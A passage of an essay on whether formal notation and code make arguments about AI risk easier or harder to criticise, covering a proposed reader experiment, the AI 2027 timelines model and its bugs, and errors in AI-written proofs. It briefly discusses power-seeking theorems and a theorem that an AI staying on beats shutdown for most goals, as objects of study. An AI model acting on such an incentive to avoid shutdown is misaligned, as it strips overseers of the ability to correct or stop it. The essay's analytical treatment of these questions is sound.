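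Readers of a long argument also have a chance to correct their first impression. Eriksson paid his participants 50 cents for about five minutes' work and gave them no derivation to check, whereas a researcher who spends a week on a theorem may start out impressed and end up sceptical. But this applies only to people who study the theorem closely, and one critic of the power-seeking theorems doubted that many readers had worked through the 20 or so definitions needed to understand them.

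Even careful readers may look for mistakes in the wrong place. In *When and why people perform mindless math*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022) ran three studies with 3,193 people and found that including numbers in a problem leads people to calculate even when the answer requires no calculation. In an invented example, people are told the prices of a pen and a notebook and that Ann bought only the pen, then asked how much she spent. Some people would add the two prices. In one of the studies, making the problems more numerically demanding led to more needless calculation and fewer correct answers. Someone reading Carlsmith's estimate might similarly check the multiplication and forget to ask whether the premises mean anything precise. This is an extrapolation, because Lawson and colleagues studied how people solve problems, not how much they trust arguments.

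### A test with arguments about AI

A better experiment would use one argument about AI, such as the small theorem about shutdown, and vary only how it is written. One group would read it in prose. Another would read the same steps in relevant symbols, with S for the outcomes a system can bring about if it stays on and S_off for those that can follow shutdown. A third would read the prose with an equation from an unrelated field. The first group's version would need an extra sentence of similar length, so that readers did not favour the others just for containing more.

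Each text would contain one planted mistake, of one of two kinds:

- **A mistake in the derivation.** The text shows that staying on is at least as good as shutdown for every goal, then concludes that it is always strictly better.
- **A mistake in applying the model.** The text mentions that operators often repair and restart their systems, which makes new outcomes possible, but still assumes that a system that stays on can reach every outcome that could follow shutdown.

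Defenders of formalisation would expect relevant symbols to help readers find the first mistake, while critics would expect symbols to distract readers from the second. They could both be right, but an experiment that included only one kind of mistake couldn't show that.

Participants would first give the probability that the conclusion is true of real AI systems. The experimenters would then ask whether the text contains a mistake and where. This question would come second because it would make people more suspicious. Other participants would read corrected versions. If relevant symbols raised belief in the flawed and corrected texts equally, they would be persuading readers without helping them judge the argument. If they raised belief in the corrected texts and lowered it in the flawed ones, they would be clarifying the argument. If irrelevant symbols raised belief, that would be the clearest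 evidence of unearned credibility.

Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each, where *d* is the difference between the group means, measured in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.2, that comes to 400 people per group. Three ways of writing the argument and three kinds of text (two flawed and one corrected) would make nine groups and 3,600 people, compared with about 60 people in Tal and Wansink's first experiment.

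Researchers could recruit enough members of the public online, but not enough AI experts. Each expert would have to judge several arguments written in different ways, so that fewer experts are needed. The arguments should include some that AI is dangerous and some that it is safe, because experts with firm views may find mistakes more easily in arguments for the other side. The arguments should also be new to the experts, many of whom will already know what is wrong with the famous ones.

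## Whether formal work is harder or easier to criticise

A mistake in a formal argument does little harm if somebody finds it quickly. How quickly that happens depends on how many people read the argument closely and how likely each is to notice the mistake. Formalisation may reduce the number of readers while making each remaining reader more likely to find a mistake.

### The cost of reading equations

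*Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* (Fawcett and Higginson, 2012) compared the number of equations per page in biology papers with the number of citations the papers received. As The Aperiodical reported, papers had 28 per cent fewer citations for each additional equation per page in the main text. The most mathematical papers received about half as many citations as those with little or no mathematics. Equations in an appendix made no difference.

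The epidemiologists Chitnis and Smith (2012) replied that readers should also make an effort to understand theory, which may be good advice but does not dispute the citation counts. A more serious problem is that papers with many equations usually contain more theory. Most biologists do empirical work and may have little use for theory however an author presents it, so citation counts cannot show whether the equations or the theory put readers off. The result for appendices suggests that presentation matters, although authors who move their equations to an appendix may also write a clearer main text.

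People can also cite a paper without checking it, but a paper with few readers has few potential critics. Suppose 20 people read an argument closely, and each has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular mistake. The chance that at least one notices is 64 per cent. If equations put off half of these readers, it falls to 40 per cent. But if the formal version also doubles each remaining reader's chance of noticing, it rises to 65 per cent. Defenders of formalisation can therefore accept the complaint that few people understood the power-seeking theorems and still claim that those few had a better chance of finding mistakes.

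In the University of Bristol's *Scientists struggle with mathematical details*, Fawcett and Higginson recommended adding more explanation to the equations. Since journals have little space, they thought moving some equations to an appendix might be the most practical solution. Moving equations may attract readers, but not people who check the mathematics.

### The timelines model behind "AI 2027"

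In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. The group put its modelling in appendices and published the code. One appendix forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

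The simpler of its two methods extends a trend in AI time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI has an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes, which first doubles in about 4.5 months, and calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the main forecasters, set this threshold at 10 years, and another, Nikola Jurkovic, set it at 1.5 months. The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, which brings the date forward. It runs many times with different values for most of the inputs and produces a range of dates.

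In about 45 per cent of the runs, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the first doubling takes 6 months. The next takes 5.4 months, the one after that 4.86, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

6 + 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.9² + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

The first doubling takes 6 of the 60 months and leaves 54, the second leaves 48.6, and each later one takes a tenth of the time left. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 60 months, whatever it was at the start. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the model, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

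The table compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 6 months. It counts a year of work as 2,000 hours and leaves out the extra speed from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Months if every doubling takes 6 months | Months if each takes 10 per cent less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 60 | 39 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 98 | 49 |
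| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 313 | just under 60 |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the forecast by nearly 18 years with ordinary exponential growth, but by less than 11 months with the accelerating curve. The accelerating curve also reduces the effect of the forecasters' disagreement about the threshold from 38 months to 10. That threshold is a bridge principle because it links a score on METR's tasks to the ability to replace human programmers.

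### The critique and what the authors changed

The blogger titotal (2025), a computational physicist who says he is no expert on AI, examined the curve that June in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The published description contained almost no equations, so he derived the formula from the statement that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time. When he used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, he got a complex number, because the curve had already reached infinity before then. He granted that a formula can fail eventually and still be a good approximation for a few years, but he thought AI 2027 gave little reason to choose this one.

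A Reddit user had already run the full model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median was 2035. The full model's forecast was therefore more sensitive to the starting horizon than the accelerating curve was.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, accepts the calculation but argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. If doublings become faster as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should have a longer first doubling. For example, an AI that starts with a 7.5-minute horizon would take 6.67 months to reach 15 minutes, and the 60 months would begin only after that.

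This is a good reply to the example with nanoseconds. It also shows how much the result depends on the other inputs. If each doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 120 months, and if each takes 15 per cent less, after 40 months. The original model fixed the reduction at 10 per cent in every accelerating run. Lifland allowed it to vary in an update released shortly before the critique.

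titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it gave sensible results for the past. It implied that AI research was going 66 per cent faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was between 3 and 30 per cent. The authors traced this to a bug. In Lifland's version, AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between them, the code used √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the gain above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. The published model therefore had AI speeding up research too much, too early.

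Fixing this bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. These figures are for the simpler method, which the authors did not prefer. The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

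Other complaints were about differences between the code and the text. The second method starts from the date when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The text described fitting a curve to past scores, but titotal found that the code used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. The authors replied that the forecasters had adjusted the fitted curve by judgement, and they clarified the text. titotal made a mistake here too: he first wrote that the text left out this input, then apologised after learning that it was in a table.

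He also objected to a graph on the website that showed an accelerating curve passing close to METR's data. According to the caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier, but the model used 10 per cent, and Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the curve. Two of the project's authors had shared versions of this graph when new results appeared to fit it. The authors apologised, but argued that a curve from the real model would have made the new results look like stronger support for their forecast. Long after the critique, they found another bug that titotal had missed in the graph's code.

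They still defended the accelerating curve and now thought it deserved more than 45 per cent of the weight, mainly because an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. They also argued that later doublings should be easier because skills such as planning and correcting mistakes carry over between long tasks. titotal had doubted this, since an AI has fewer worked examples of long tasks to learn from. He drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's 11 data points, if one accepts plausible reasons for ignoring some of them. The curves' forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The authors liked this part of the critique and agreed that different lines through the data lead to different conclusions.

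By the time they replied, the authors were preparing a new model with later dates overall, and they considered 2027 less likely than when they published the story. Longterm Wiki describes a January 2026 post in which they corrected media reports about their updated forecasts and said they had never been confident that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2027. They had also added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later.

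### Whether prose would have allowed the same critique

Some of the critique needed only prose. A reader can derive the 60 months from the sentence "each successive doubling takes 10% less time", and the dispute over whether long tasks share skills involves no mathematics. But titotal needed the code to discover that the fitted RE-Bench curve was not an input, and the authors needed it to explain the strange results for the past.

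Readers of an essay arguing that superhuman coders might well arrive in 2027 would have had no way to discover that the forecast depended on AI speeding up research threefold halfway through. A sceptic could reply that an essay would not have contained a bug in the first place. This is true, but the code let the authors measure how much a mistake mattered. Someone who finds a bad argument in an essay can seldom show that the forecast should move by nine months.

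titotal's critique took an unusual amount of work. It was almost as long as the text he was criticising, even though the model had only about 300 lines of code. *AI 2027* had hundreds of reviewers before publication, by its authors' account, but the bug was still there. *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had experimented with the code and turned off the accelerating curve because it looked suspicious, but had not noticed how strange it was. *AI 2027*'s authors helped titotal by answering his questions and checking his draft. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of his work, but argues that he sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

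The critique also came after the story had spread. titotal quoted the authors' report that almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched one interview. We can't tell how many of them relied on the model, or would have believed the story without it. titotal wrote that he had seen people base life decisions on the model, and he suspected that its apparent rigour had helped the story go viral. The authors answered that everyone has to make decisions that depend on when powerful AI will arrive, such as whether to go to law school, and that using a model alongside intuition is better than using intuition alone. Publishing the code made the model easier to criticise, but anyone who acted on it in the first two months did so without this critique.

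### Errors in published proofs

The bugs in the timelines model were mistakes in implementing what its authors intended. Mathematicians make such mistakes too. Gwern Branwen's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects estimates and stories about how often this happens, and acknowledges that they are anecdotal. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviewed mathematical papers, reportedly said that most of the new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. An acquaintance of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport guessed an error rate of one in three. The two guesses are fairly close, but they may refer to different kinds of error.

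Branwen thinks bad proofs of true theorems are much more common than bad proofs of false ones. German publishers hired the mathematician Olga Taussky-Todd to correct the many errors in David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition. After three years, she had repaired every paper but one without major changes to the theorems. But false theorems do sometimes survive. Mathematicians believed that Josip Plemelj had solved one of Hilbert's famous problems in 1908, until Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989.

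If mathematicians often reach true results through faulty proofs, they must have some other sense of what is true. Branwen quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who suspects that this sense works only within their own field and that nobody has a similar one for assessing risks. A faulty proof about AI risk may therefore be more likely to have a false conclusion than a faulty proof in geometry, because its author has less experience of being right about the subject.

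Checking only the proof also misses much of what matters. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that, before the test of the first atomic bomb, a physicist asked him to check calculations of the probability that the bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. The arithmetic seemed correct to Hamming, but he did not know whether the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen were right, because nobody could do experiments at the energies needed. The physicist replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

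### Proofs that machines write and check

Lean, a widely used proof assistant, checks every step by computer, so it can do Hamming's part of the job more reliably than he could. Software bugs or hardware faults can still cause trouble, but Lean would catch a slip like the one in Lucas's inequality.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the results took an average of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro's standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

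Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Alex Townsend of Cornell University said he was not surprised that an error had spread between manuscripts, and that OpenAI should have announced the verified ones first.

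Even a computer-checked proof in Lean may not support the text that accompanies it. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a Lean version with the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thought the Lean version was probably a correct solution, and OpenAI said that its models might have found two different proofs. But the computer checked only the Lean proof, so readers can't rely on that check to trust the written argument.

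Mathematicians can compare a formal statement of the Navier-Stokes problem with an existing precise statement, but most claims about AI risk have no precise statement to compare with. Suppose a developer proves in Lean that an AI system never issues any of 200 commands on a list called "dangerous". The proof can be correct even if the system can do serious damage with a command that isn't on the list. Lean would also accept the small theorem about shutdown, whatever S_off stood for in the real world.

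### When formality is cheap

For most of this debate, formalising an argument took time and skill, so a formal argument was some evidence that its author had been careful. Suppose that half of all authors are careful, and that 60 per cent of careful authors formalise their arguments but only 10 per cent of careless ones do. A reader who sees a formal argument can then be 86 per cent confident that its author was careful. If AI makes formalising so easy that 90 per cent of both groups do it, that confidence falls to 50 per cent, the same as before the reader knew the argument was formal.

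A computer-checked proof keeps its value, unlike unchecked symbols, because the check does not depend on the author's care. Authors therefore have a reason to supply checked proofs, and readers have a reason to ask for them, at least where the derivation is the difficult part. Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk would gain almost nothing from a computer check, since anyone can verify the multiplication with a calculator.

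Formal work that takes little effort to produce also uses up the time of the people who can criticise it. If a specialist needed a week for each of OpenAI's manuscripts, reading them all would take nearly 14 years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his area, number theory, and thought seven were relevant, of which only one had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Others were more enthusiastic, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable.

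OpenAI's manuscripts drew expert scrutiny because they claimed to solve famous problems. Few machine-written arguments about AI risk would get as much. A sign error in a proof is also a mistake everyone can agree on, whereas a long, symbol-filled argument that AI is certain to be safe, or certain to be fatal, may have no such mistake. Its faults may all be in what the symbols stand for. An expert could reasonably ignore such an argument, but a reader with no mathematical training might take the lack of published objections as a sign that it is sound.

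Mathematicians have begun to propose rules for publishing AI-written mathematics. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, an independent advisory panel that OpenAI set up urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, and not to use results as marketing. OpenAI consulted the panel about the October release, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had not published the prompts. Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve, so that others could judge its reliability.

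These rules would help readers find out where a proof came from. A formal argument about AI risk would also need a list of what each symbol stands for and evidence that real systems fit the description. Readers could start with that list and decide whether the proof was worth checking.
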